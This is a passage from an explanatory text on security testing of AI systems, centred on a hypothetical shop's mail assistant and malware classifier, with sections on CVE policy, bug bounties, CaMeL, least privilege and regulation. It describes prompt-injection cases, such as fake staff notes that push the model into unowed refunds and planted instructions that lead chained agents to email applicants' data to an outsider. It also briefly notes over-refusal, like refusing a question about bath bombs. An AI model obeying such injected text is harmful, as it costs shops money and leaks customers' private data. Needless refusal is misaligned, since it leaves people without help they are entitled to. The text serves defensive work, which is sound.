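Reported attachments may include contracts and invoices, so privacy also matters. An outsider who could query both last week's and this week's classifier might infer from the changed scores which files had just joined the collection. Keeping the scores secret makes this harder. Differential privacy would limit what the outsider could infer, but the privacy loss adds up with each retraining. With ε = 0.5 for each weekly run, a file that stays in the collection for a year could face a total ε of 26 under the simplest rule, which adds the weekly values. That is practically no guarantee. If the shop deleted reported files after four weeks, the total would be 2. The gang would then have to replace its poisoned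 files every month, but the classifier might also stop detecting real malware that employees had reported in the spring.

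## Fixing, retesting and reporting weaknesses

The shop's tester now has a list of weaknesses, some of which will be much easier to fix than others. One is that the permission layer accepts negative refunds, which lets a customer collect too much. Another is that the language model submits requests for refunds nobody is owed when an email contains a fake note from staff.

### Closing a flaw in the permission layer

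Random testing may have found the refund flaw with a sequence of 80 requests. The tester deletes requests one at a time until three are left: $200, −$150 and $150. The recorded total goes from $200 to $50 and back to $200, so the code allows all three. The payment provider ignores the negative request, and the shop pays out $350.

The programmer finds the cause in the line that compares the new total with $200, because nothing before it checks that the amount is positive. The patch is two lines long:

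```
if amount <= 0:
    refuse(request)
```

The tester turns the three requests into a permanent test:

```
order = new_order()
for amount in [200, -150, 150]:
    request_refund(order, amount)
assert money_paid(order) <= 200
```

Testers should run this test on the old code first. It fails there, with $350 paid, and passes on the new code, with $200 paid. If it had also passed on the old code, it would not have been testing this flaw.

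A code patch can do damage too, for example by blocking negative refunds if employees had been entering them to cancel mistaken ones. But the programmer can search for every place in the code that creates a refund, and the patch doesn't affect how the parser reads an attachment. The tester closes the report, and the test runs again after every later change.

### Repairing the response to a fake staff note

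The fake note raised the language model's wrong refund requests from 2 to 30 in 100 messages, but there is no line of code to correct in the model. The shop can filter incoming mail or change the system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), and the supplier can train the model further.

| Repair | Attack it may miss | Honest mail it may harm |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks messages resembling known fake notes | A note worded as a routine step in the returns process | A complaint that quotes a real email from the returns department |
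| A system prompt stating that customers' messages never contain staff decisions | A false returns policy in the document store | A customer who truthfully reports what an employee promised |
| Further training on fake notes | A style of attack absent from the training examples | Potentially any message, since the same weights produce every reply |

Repairs often miss variants of the original attack, as Nasr and colleagues showed with adaptive attacks in 2025. OpenAI's training of GPT-5-Mini in 2026 was worth doing because it cut the paid testers' success rate by about two-thirds. But the weakness remained, whereas the two-line patch closed the refund flaw.

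The harm to other behaviour is clearest in image networks, which lose a good deal of accuracy when developers train them to be easy to verify. A language model may instead become too cautious and refuse a request because of one harmful-sounding word, such as "bomb" in a customer's question about bath bombs. *Which Words a Model Fears* reports this kind of refusal, but it does not compare models before and after a repair, so it doesn't show how much caution a particular repair adds.

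The tester therefore has to measure both effects on the shop's own mail. Suppose the new system prompt cuts wrong refunds from 30 to 4 per 100 messages with fake notes, but also cuts correct refunds from 95 to 88 per 100 customers who are owed one. Whether the change is worth making depends on how many fake notes the shop receives and what it costs to turn away an honest customer. A report that gave only the first pair of numbers would make the new prompt look like a clear improvement.

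The tester should also keep some of the fake notes away from whoever makes the repair. If all 300 known notes go into the filter's training data, a perfect score on them shows very little about how the filter handles new wording. Using 200 for the repair and holding back 100 for the retest gives the tester some idea of this. An adaptive search against the repaired system is still necessary, because the same people probably wrote both sets of notes in similar ways.

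### Spectre, internet routing and other unfixable flaws

Sinha and colleagues object that conventional systems also have weaknesses without a clean fix. Spectre is a family of flaws in modern processors, which save time by predicting which instructions will come next and running them early. A wrong prediction can leave traces that another program can use to work out secret data. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about where to send internet traffic, has no built-in way to check whether that information is true, and it is too entrenched to replace.

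In both cases, engineers patch the exploits they know about, add safeguards that make attacks harder, and add layers of defence around the weak part. Sinha and colleagues recommend the same for models. They also suggest that testers treat an unpatchable weakness as a class and record each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability.

The comparison with Spectre and BGP is a fair guide to what to do next, but it is weaker evidence that code and models are alike, since Spectre and BGP are famous partly because they are exceptions. Engineers also understand what causes those flaws. A processor without speculative execution would be slow but would not have the Spectre flaw, while nobody knows how to build a malware classifier that can't be evaded, whatever the sacrifice in performance. Sinha and colleagues point out that researchers have studied altered images for more than a decade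 with little progress on robustness. They see one advantage for AI in that the world does not yet depend on insecure AI designs as it depends on BGP.

Security teams already distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which makes an attack harder or less harmful but leaves the weakness in place. The shop can mark the negative refund "fixed", but it should mark the fake staff note "mitigated" and record its measured success rate, the model version and a date for the next test.

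### A regression test that hides ten regressions

Suppose the shop has stored 1,000 attacks from earlier tests. The current model fails on 40 of them. The supplier releases an update, and the tester runs all 1,000 again:

| | New model resists | New model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model resisted | 950 | 10 | 960 |
| Old model failed | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 980 | 20 | 1,000 |

The supplier can truthfully announce that the failure rate has fallen from 4% to 2%. But ten attacks now succeed that didn't before, and the tester can't see this from the totals. If the 30 repaired attacks only produced rude replies and the ten new ones produce refunds, the shop is worse off. So the tester should store the result of every attack under every version and compare the versions attack by attack.

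With conventional code, one new failure is normally enough to hold back a release. The programmer finds the change that caused it, undoes that change and keeps the rest. Nobody has a dependable way to do this with retrained weights. When retraining repairs 30 failures and introduces ten new ones, both result from the same adjustment, so the developers have to accept or reject the whole update.

Random variation between runs makes it harder to compare the old and new models. If 100 of the stored attacks each work 20% of the time and the update changes nothing, running each attack once on each model would produce about 16 apparent repairs and 16 apparent regressions (100 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 16). A rule that blocked any update with a new failure would block almost every such update.

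In the shop's test, 40 results changed, 30 for the better and 10 for the worse. If the update had made no difference, each change would have been equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this favourable would occur about once in 900 tests. The overall improvement is therefore almost certainly real. To find out which of the ten apparent regressions are real, the tester runs each attack 20 times on both versions. An attack that succeeds in none of the 20 runs on the old model and 15 on the new one is a true regression. One that succeeds three times on each was already unreliable on the old model, and the earlier test showed a difference by chance. The 30 apparent repairs need the same check.

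Retest results are easier to compare for the malware classifier, because it gives a file practically the same score every time. If the threshold has not changed and the classifier allows an altered ransomware file that it blocked last week, the weekly retraining caused the change.

Stored attacks also become less useful over time because people developed them against older models. A new model may do well on the stored set mainly because nobody has attacked that model yet. Each important update therefore needs a new search for attacks as well as the regression test, and testers add whatever they find to the stored set.

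### When the supplier changes the model without notice

All this assumes that the shop knows about the update. The shop rents its language model, and the supplier may replace the weights, or a filter in front of them, overnight. Because the shop's code stays the same, the change doesn't trigger its tests.

In November 2026, Amazon disclosed a flaw in Kiro Web, an online programming tool. A stranger could plant content that ran commands in a subscriber's environment when the agent repeated it to the user. According to the vulnerability record reproduced with Common Weakness Enumeration's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, the attack worked with specific models, such as DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5. The code that failed to clean the content was there whichever model the agent used, so a customer could have exposed or hidden the flaw just by switching models.

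The simplest precaution is to rent a fixed, dated version, if the supplier offers one, and to get a promise of notice before the supplier withdraws it. The shop can then test the replacement while the old version is still running. It should also log the version name returned with each reply, although the supplier could change a filter without changing the name.

The shop can also send the model a small set of test emails every day. This can reveal a large change in behaviour but is a poor way to find new weaknesses. If an update makes the model vulnerable to ten of the 1,000 stored attacks, a daily set of 50 picked at random from the 1,000 has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten. When the daily results change, the tester should run the full regression test. Until it finishes, the permission layer can send every refund request to an employee. This takes some staff time, but it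 works even if the shop can't go back to the old model.

### The dispute over CVE numbers

When a weakness affects other people's systems, whoever finds it has to describe it in a way that everyone can look up. For conventional software, the standard label is a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, such as CVE-2025-32434 for the flaw in PyTorch's model loader. MITRE, a US non-profit, runs the programme with government backing, and authorised companies and agencies assign the numbers.

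A CVE number can oblige US civilian agencies to patch a flaw. Rules tell them to patch all "known" vulnerabilities, which in practice means those in the National Vulnerability Database, and that database lists only flaws with a CVE number (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020, *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*). Commercial scanners also match software versions to CVE numbers. A weakness without one may therefore get little attention, although the US cybersecurity agency CISA reminded agencies in August 2026 that the CVE programme is "not a comprehensive list" (*Policy Pulse*, 2026).

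NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues against assigning CVEs to models. It asks whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a CVE would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. It argues that any model strangers can query freely is open to evasion, copying and leaks of training data, so a CVE would add nothing to what is already known. In its view, these risks should be handled in the application, which can limit access, monitor queries and filter output. If a model file runs hostile code as it loads, NVIDIA places the fault in the file format or the framework.

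NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing on a hostile query. The comparison doesn't extend to repair, because parameterised queries prevent SQL injection but have no equivalent for a prompt or an altered ransomware file. Assigning the vulnerability number to the application may give its owner a deadline they cannot meet.

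NVIDIA's answer to its first question is also unconvincing, because a malware classifier that passes ransomware has failed at its intended function. NVIDIA argues that a model fooled by an altered input is applying its parameters as trained. That is true, but the faulty permission layer was also running its instructions as written. The second question is better, because a number that helps nobody choose a safer version has little use.

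NVIDIA makes one exception, for a model deliberately backdoored through its training data, because the poisoned weights are a specific file that people can name, track and replace. Even then, NVIDIA thinks that checking where the file came from will often be the better approach.

OpenAI's policy of November 2025 covers technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data (OpenAI, 2025). It excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems of model behaviour or content, which have separate reporting channels. OpenAI generally assigns numbers to flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers. Most people use its models through those servers, so many serious flaws might never receive a number.

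There is some logic to not assigning CVE numbers to flaws in hosted services, since customers can't install a patch on OpenAI's servers. But Amazon assigned CVE-2026-136267 to the Kiro Web flaw, even though it had already dealt with the problem and customers didn't need to do anything to fix it. Subscribers can learn from the record that a stranger might have run commands in their environment between May and October 2026, which is a good reason to check for damage.

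The security company Zafran's *No CVE, No Problem* argues that the lack of CVE identifiers slows the path from discovery to repair, and Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* calls for new AI vulnerability standards within the CVE programme. Both companies may be right, but they sell security products and so have an interest in a longer CVE list.

### CERT/CC's attempt to report misclassification

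CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published a note, VU#425163, stating that an attacker can make classifiers trained by gradient descent give wrong answers. Gradient descent is the usual training method, so the note covers most modern classifiers. Spring and colleagues, several of whom worked at CERT/CC, then asked whether this vulnerability should get a CVE number.

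They concluded that it did under the rules in force in 2020. The rules treated a violation of a product's security policy as a vulnerability, and a limit on a classifier's error rate could count as such a policy. If a design could not be used securely, the design itself was to receive a single identifying number. One precedent was MD5, a hashing method that received a number because attackers can create two files with the same hash.

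Many of CERT/CC's analysts disliked the result. Nobody owns gradient descent, so there is no supplier to notify. Some classifiers never receive input from an attacker. Many organisations must repair every numbered flaw by a deadline, which they can't do if no repair exists. These analysts preferred an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of general kinds of mistake. The paper doesn't choose between the two.

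Spring and colleagues also considered assigning vulnerability numbers to individual trained models. Their example was a T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from two well-known object detectors. A number for one model and one threat allows more useful advice, such as adding an infrared camera, because it would be harder to make a pattern that fools the camera. But they believed that every trained model was vulnerable to an attacker who knew its defences, so every released model would have unresolved vulnerability numbers indefinitely. Researchers might respond by sharing fewer models.

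### CWE-1427 and the CVE programme's playbook

Prompt injection now has its own entry, CWE-1427, in the Common Weakness Enumeration. The entry applies when a product builds prompts from outside data so that the model cannot tell users' input from the developer's instructions. A researcher at the security company Praetorian submitted the entry in June 2024, and its maintainers last revised it in October 2026.

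The entry's title, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting", is a little unfortunate because it implies that proper neutralisation exists. The catalogue files the entry under command injection, for which proper neutralisation does exist. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called this comparison dangerous. According to the guidance, jailbreaks and prompts built from third-party sources that the product should not have trusted may have a different root cause. A fake policy in the shop's document store might therefore belong under another entry.

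By early December 2026, 32 vulnerability records cited CWE-1427, the category for prompt injection. At least one seems to cite it by mistake, since it describes a flaw in the IBM i operating system that lets a user gain extra privileges through an ordinary library call, with no language model involved. The count is tiny for a year with more than 100,000 recorded vulnerabilities, but it is a poor measure of how common prompt injection is, because many cases never get a CVE number.

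The CVE programme has been working on its own guidance. The CVE Board (2025) heard in January 2025 that its AI working group had surveyed members on which cases should receive a CVE number and got "surprisingly mixed results". A working draft was circulating by May, according to the CVE Program (2025), and the Board saw a draft playbook in October. It covered flaws in loading model files and prompt injection. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications rather than in models, which is close to NVIDIA's position. The Board had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post, and it was not on the Board's agenda in September 2026.

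At that September meeting, the CVE Board (2026) was preparing to require that each CVE number cover only one vulnerability, a rule that could be hard to apply to models. According to Spring and colleagues, two flaws in code usually count as separate vulnerabilities if they can be fixed independently. Two rewordings of a fake staff note don't have separate fixes, and retraining a model against one may improve or worsen its response to the other.

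### Three cases for a CVE number

The positions differ less than they seem to once they meet particular cases.

| Case | NVIDIA | A supplier with OpenAI's policy | The 2020 rules, as CERT/CC's researchers read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a product | Yes, for the application | Probably, if it exposes data and customers install the software; generally not if it runs on the supplier's servers | Yes, if it violates the product's security policy |
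| Evadable classifier | No | Unclear, since the supplier could call it model behaviour | Yes, though many analysts preferred a weakness entry |
| Backdoored weight file | Possibly | Probably, if the supplier distributed the file and an attacker could exploit it | Yes, since a trained model can count as a product |

A CVE number can work for prompt injection in a product as it does for any other software flaw. In February 2025, GitLab, a company whose software stores and manages code, received CVE-2024-3303 for a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private issue. The CVE record lists the affected versions, so an administrator knows what to install. The number covers only the reported route to the data, and the repaired version may still be vulnerable to other injections.

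An evadable classifier is the hardest case. NVIDIA is right about the class of weakness but wrong about some instances. "Attackers can evade this classifier" is true of all such classifiers and belongs in the weakness catalogue. But suppose one block of unused data gets any ransomware past version 4 of the shop's classifier, and the supplier retrains version 5 to stop it. With a CVE number, every customer would then know to upgrade. Apple has done something similar. It received CVE-2019-8760 for a flaw in Face ID, its face recognition system, and fixed it by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Sinha and colleagues' division between classes and specific exploits covers both the general weakness and the version 4 flaw.

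Agreement is strongest on how to handle a backdoored weight file. A hash identifies it exactly, and the remedy is to delete it and install a clean one. Copies that other companies have fine-tuned are harder to deal with, because they may contain the same backdoor under different hashes. Somebody would have to trace them through bills of materials that may be incomplete.

### What a severity score leaves out

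Most CVE records come with a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The scorer records whether an attacker can attack over a network, how complex the attack is, and whether it requires a login or some action by a user. The scorer then rates the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability in a reasonable worst case, and a formula combines these ratings into the score.

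Spring and colleagues scored VU#425163 by its reasonable worst case and got the maximum of 10.0, because some classifiers steer cars and could cause a crash. The same score would apply to a classifier that sorts holiday photographs. Spring and colleagues suspected that the fault was in the scoring system, which also fits medical devices and industrial equipment badly.

A score for a particular product is more sensible but can still vary. The Kiro Web flaw scores 8.8 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 7.5 under version 4.0. Version 4.0 has a separate entry for conditions an attack depends on, and Amazon marked it "present", probably because the attack needed certain models.

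Neither version measures how often an attack succeeds. If the shop's assistant pays a $150 refund in response to 3% of fake notes, a hundred notes will cost the shop $450 on average. At a success rate of 0.05%, they would cost $7.50 on average. Both cases could easily get the same base score. That score would also leave out the $200 cap, unless the scorer rated the whole assistant instead of the model alone.

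A useful score for a model weakness needs to include at least the success rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts, the actions the model can take, and the version tested. It also needs an expiry date, because an update can change the success rate. Reporting these items separately may be better than combining them into one number. CISA already keeps its assessments separate in many records. For Kiro Web, it noted no known exploitation, an attack that can't easily be automated, and total technical impact.

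At a July forum of the CVE Program (2026), NVIDIA's Erick Galinkin warned that AI-assisted reports can exaggerate severity, especially when someone simply asks a model for a severity score. Models may do better when they rate each part of the score against its definition.

### Bug bounties for model weaknesses

A bug bounty pays outsiders who report flaws. The rules are simple for the negative refund. The first person to send a working example gets the money, and a later report is a duplicate if the same patch fixes it. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in April that most disclosure programmes still treated AI services like ordinary web interfaces and had no categories for the ways models fail.

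A bounty for the mail assistant would first need a clear definition of success. A goal such as "make it request a refund on this test order, which has no valid claim" can be checked from the log, whereas people could disagree about whether a tester had met the goal "make the assistant misbehave". OpenAI set the paid testers of GPT-5-Mini checkable goals like the first.

The rules should also state how reliably an attack must work. The shop might require five successes in 20 runs on a named version of the model. An attack that works half the time would meet that requirement more than 99% of the time, while one that works once in a hundred tries would almost never meet it. But a customer can send a hundred emails, so the shop may want to pay a smaller amount for attacks that rarely work, if the reporter supplies enough runs to measure the success rate.

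Duplicate reports are harder to handle, because somebody who has found one working note can reword it 50 times and claim 50 rewards. Nobody can trace two notes to a shared line of code, but the shop could test whether the mitigation for the first note also stops the second. If it does, the second is a duplicate. If the second note still works, the reporter has found something the shop needs to know.

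The shop also has to say when reporters may publish. OpenAI asks them to wait until it has a solution or a "sufficient mitigation". For code, the wait normally ends with a patch, but a model weakness may never get one, so a reporter who promises to wait for a fix could be barred from ever publishing. Sinha and colleagues expect such weaknesses to need longer disclosure periods and more coordination, whereas Spring and colleagues observed that academic researchers usually publish attacks on machine learning without warning. If the shop set a fixed publication date, perhaps with the exact wording of the attack held back for longer, other shops with the same model could at least test their own assistants.

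## Limiting what a compromised model can do and deciding on release

Bounties and retests will keep revealing emails that mislead the language model, and sometimes an attacker will find one first. The shop can still limit what an attacker can gain from such an email, because conventional code determines which actions the model's output can cause.

### Least privilege

The principle of least privilege, which computer scientists set out in the 1970s, is that each part of a system should get only the access its job requires. The mail parser needs to read incoming messages but doesn't need to write to the payment log, so the shop can run it under an account without write access to that log.

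Limiting what a compromised parser can do is a precaution against a failure that testing and repair can make rare. Such limits are the main defence for the language model, because testers already know that it sometimes follows outsiders' instructions and have measured how often. David C advises designers to assume that an attacker can use prompt injection to do anything that direct access to the model's tools would allow.

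*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that least privilege is also harder to apply to agents. People value agents for their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them many tools at the start. Developers can limit the list of tools, the arguments of each call, and the data a tool returns. In the mail assistant, `find_order` could return the delivery status without the address, and the permission layer could take the card number from the order record rather than from the model's output. *ToolFence* (2026) similarly argues that permission to use a payment tool is too coarse if the model can still choose the recipient.

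The malware classifier has no tools, but its "harmless" verdict lets a file reach an employee's computer. If employees open attachments in an isolated viewer that can't reach the shop's files, ransomware that evades the classifier has little to encrypt.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. A stranger can't look up orders on the shop's website, so the model shouldn't be able to while reading a stranger's mail. A verified customer can view their own orders and file a refund claim, so the model could do both for them. If the software adds a document that someone else wrote, the model should keep only the privileges that both people have.

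Applied strictly, the rule stops the assistant from paying refunds, since customers can't issue refunds to themselves. The model would file a claim, and conventional code or an employee would decide whether to approve it.

It also matters when an agent loses access to its tools. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, studies agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares each agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and limits but never obeys outsiders. The real agent counts as secure if it has no leaks that the imaginary agent lacks. Dongol proved that this holds if, when the agent first reads untrusted text, a monitor permanently revokes every tool an injection could call. If the monitor revokes them later, an agent could read a hostile email, then a secret, and leak the secret before it loses the ability to send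 mail.

The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't apply to a wrong refund that reveals nothing. In practice, the shop's assistant also can't give up its reply tool before reading a message, because it has to reply afterward.

### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, leaves the tools available but stops outside text from choosing which of them run. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe its parts. Applied to a refund email, with the shop's standing instructions as the trusted request, it would work like this:

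1. A planning model receives the shop's instructions and the descriptions of the tools, but not the customer's message. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional code, runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from the message, the interpreter calls a quarantined model. This second model reads the message but has no tools, and it returns a value such as an order number.
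4. The interpreter stores the value with two tags, one for where it came from and one for who may read it. It also tracks which later values depend on it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy. This is an ordinary function that examines the tool, the arguments and their tags, and then allows or refuses the call.

The planning model's program might look like this, with `customer` standing for an identity that conventional code has verified:

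```
claim = read_mail("order number and reason", message)
order = find_order(claim.number, customer)
if claim.reason == "damaged":
    request_refund(order, order.price, order.card)
reply = read_mail("draft an answer", message, order)
send_reply(customer, reply)
```

A fake staff note may fool the quarantined model, but it can't add a second refund or a message to a new address, because the program contains neither. A policy can also require that the amount and the card come from the order record, and that the recipient of a reply be allowed to read every value in it.

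The note can still cause the quarantined model to return "damaged", which triggers the refund. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering, because outside data selects among steps already in the plan. But a customer could get the same refund by falsely claiming that the vase arrived broken. CaMeL prevents this injection from achieving more than such a lie would, and the shop has to limit those lies by other means.

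### What the separation costs

The original evaluation of CaMeL used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks for agents, such as paying a bill, with hostile instructions planted in the data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in that evaluation, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

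CaMeL reduced task completion more in later evaluations. Peters-Gill and colleagues applied it to each agent in a team and ran 112 industrial tasks with five models. The share of completed tasks fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so developers must describe every output's format in advance.

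On a separate set of attacks, CaMeL cut the average success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. The strongest models gained little by this measure, because without CaMeL the attacks succeeded only 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But these attacks were fixed, and an adaptive attacker would probably do better against the undefended models.

CaMeL did worst on open-ended work. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all do, for example because the agent reaches a web page that requires a login. Three commercial models from 2024 and 2025 completed between 52% and 60% of these tasks without a defence. With CaMeL they completed none, and no attack succeeded either. The lack of successful attacks is little evidence that CaMeL is secure, because an agent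 that completes no tasks is easy to protect.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences with adaptive attacks and found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced task completion the most on four of five models. The drop may be smaller for the shop, because most of its mail concerns deliveries, returns and refunds, which a few fixed plans can handle, and the assistant can pass unusual messages to an employee.

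### What CaMeL leaves open

Narisetty and colleagues list several gaps that remain even when CaMeL works as designed. It protects actions, so it doesn't prevent a poisoned document from leading to a misleading summary. It also has side channels. If a private value determines whether some visible step happens, an observer can learn about the value without receiving it. CaMeL also depends on data being labeled correctly at the start. If an employee pastes a customer's email into an instruction, the system treats the customer's words as the employee's.

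Something similar can happen between agents. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL separately. The first fetched job applicants' details from a database containing a planted instruction. The second put a summary in its request to the third, asking it to send the summary to a colleague. The third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it obeyed the planted instruction and emailed the details to an outsider as well. The researchers then passed instructions and outside data through separate channels, with an interpreter to enforce the separation. After that change, no attack in the benchmark succeeded, but average task completion fell by another 3.2 points. If the shop ever adds a warehouse agent, the mail assistant must not quote customers in the instructions it sends that agent.

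### Six design patterns

CaMeL is the most elaborate of six patterns in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* by Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025). All six are meant to ensure that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger a consequential action.

| Pattern | How it limits the model | What an attacker may still manage |
|---|---|---|
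| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Getting a different action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Changing the contents of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Getting the attacker's own document misjudged |
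| Dual model | One model plans without seeing the data, and another reads the data but has no tools | Tampering with the text that the second model returns |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | The planning model writes a program that an interpreter runs | Changing values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's message once the model has turned it into a request | Influencing that first request |

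One of their cases is a furniture shop's customer service assistant, for which they suggest the first and last patterns. The mail assistant could combine them. The model would read an email and choose between "send the delivery status", "file a refund claim" and "pass to an employee". A second call to the model would then draft the reply from the order record and the chosen action, without seeing the email, so a fake staff note couldn't influence the wording. However, the reply would be less personal and couldn't answer an unusual question about glazing.

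### Testing the limits without the model

The interpreter, the refund cap and the access check are conventional code, so a tester can fuzz them, unit-test them and sometimes prove them correct. The tester can also measure David C's worst case directly by replacing the language model with a program that sends hostile tool calls, as in the earlier test of the refund cap.

The test program should try every tool, including those the model has never misused. The tester also has to look for ways around the permission layer. Narisetty and colleagues recall the classical requirements that a reference monitor, the component that checks every access, be impossible to bypass or tamper with and small enough to verify. An old refund page that still accepts direct requests would fail the first requirement, however good the permission layer is.

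Employee approvals need their own test. Suppose an employee approves a $300 refund and the code records only that one large refund may now go through. A hostile email could get the model to use that approval for a different order. Dongol shows the same weakness in an agent whose user approves sending a reply without specifying its contents. The agent sends the injected message, and the monitor then blocks the reply the user wanted. The approval should therefore name the order, the amount and the card, and the tester should try to use it for something else.

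Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, built a permission layer whose core has machine-checked proofs in Lean. It enforces usage limits, allows only permitted recipients, and ties each approval to one exact call. A failed call still counts towards the limit, so an attacker can't gain extra attempts by making calls fail. The proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time, and they don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the core.

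Even a small change to such rules can go wrong. In one of their examples, an agent may delete file B once under its first permission and file A once under its second. A developer extends the first permission to cover either file. The agent now uses it up on A, so it can no longer delete B, which was a legitimate task, but can delete A twice, which was forbidden. In a trial with 51 rule changes, their checks approved all 21 that preserved legitimate work and none of the other 30.

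A permission layer that refuses everything would get a top score if judged on security tests alone, as Dongol notes. Testers should therefore also run a set of legitimate requests and count how many the layer wrongly blocks. Narisetty and colleagues measured both attack success and task completion for Progent, which checks each tool call against privilege rules. On a small open model, Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. Their own adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time, though they acknowledge that it may have been weak. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%.

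### A thousand hostile emails a day

Suppose an outsider sends the assistant 1,000 hostile emails a day, and 0.5% of them lead to a wrong refund. With the current cap of $200 per order, the expected loss is at most

1,000 × 0.005 × $200 = $1,000 a day

If the shop lowers the cap to $50, the figure falls to $250. Retraining would have to cut the success rate to 0.125% for the same effect. The drawback is that an employee then has to approve legitimate refunds between $50 and $200.

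The $250 is an average, and on about one day in 30, ten or more emails would succeed instead of five. The estimate also depends on the model, and if somebody found a text that worked every time, the loss could reach $50,000 a day. A limit on total daily refunds is more reliable because the permission layer can enforce it whatever the success rate. But the limit must leave room for legitimate refunds, and if an attacker uses it up, honest customers have to wait for an employee.

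Sending refunds only to the original card removes most of the gain from fraud. If a stranger got a refund on someone else's order, the shop would lose the money, but it would go to the customer who placed the order. A dishonest customer can profit only from their own orders, and because the cap applies to the whole order, sending 1,000 emails about one vase would get them at most $50.

### Private data in a permitted reply

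The same five successful attacks a day could do more harm without moving any money. If the model has another customer's address in its input, a hostile email may get it to include the address in a reply. The refund rules don't apply to replies, which the shop allows the assistant to send.

Dongol gives a similar example, in which an agent holds a password reset code and is allowed to send its user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. A hostile email gets the agent to include the code in its reply along with the calendar. Only the reset code is a leak by Dongol's definition, because the imaginary agent would also send the calendar to anyone who asked for a meeting, but no email would make it reveal the code.

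Searching outgoing replies for stored addresses catches only exact copies, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker may get the model to encode the data in invisible characters. Keeping other customers' addresses away from the model is safer. The shop's code can load only the verified sender's records and start each customer's session with an empty context. The model then has nobody else's address to reveal, unless a retrieved document contains one or the model memorised one in training.

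Harmful text that contains no private data is harder to prevent. The model might promise $500 in compensation or write an insult that a customer then posts online. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into verified checks on tool calls, explicitly leaves out rules on what an agent may say. The shop can use fixed templates for common replies, have an employee read the others, or accept some risk of embarrassment.

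### Laws and standards

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. It doesn't name prompt injection or set an acceptable success rate for attacks. Article 9 requires developers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they have defined in advance, which suits components that fail at a measurable rate.

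These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed most of them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) listed the European Commission's guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on risk management as still to come. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of stand-alone high-risk uses. Answering mail about returned goods is probably not one, so the shop may never have to comply with Article 15. The other documents are voluntary unless a contract or another rule requires them.

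| Document | Status | What it asks of testers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law; applies to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028 | Show resilience to attacks, including attacks specific to AI |
| ETSI EN 304 223, baseline security requirements for AI | European standard, announced in January 2026; follows the technical specification TS 104 223 of 2025 | Test before release and deployment, preferably with independent testers, and test again after major updates |
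| NIST SP 800-218A, secure development profile for generative AI | Final since July 2024 | Include models in testing policy, with red teaming and adversarial tests alongside unit and penetration tests |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Proposed in August 2025 | Select and adapt existing security controls for particular uses, such as predictive models and single agents |
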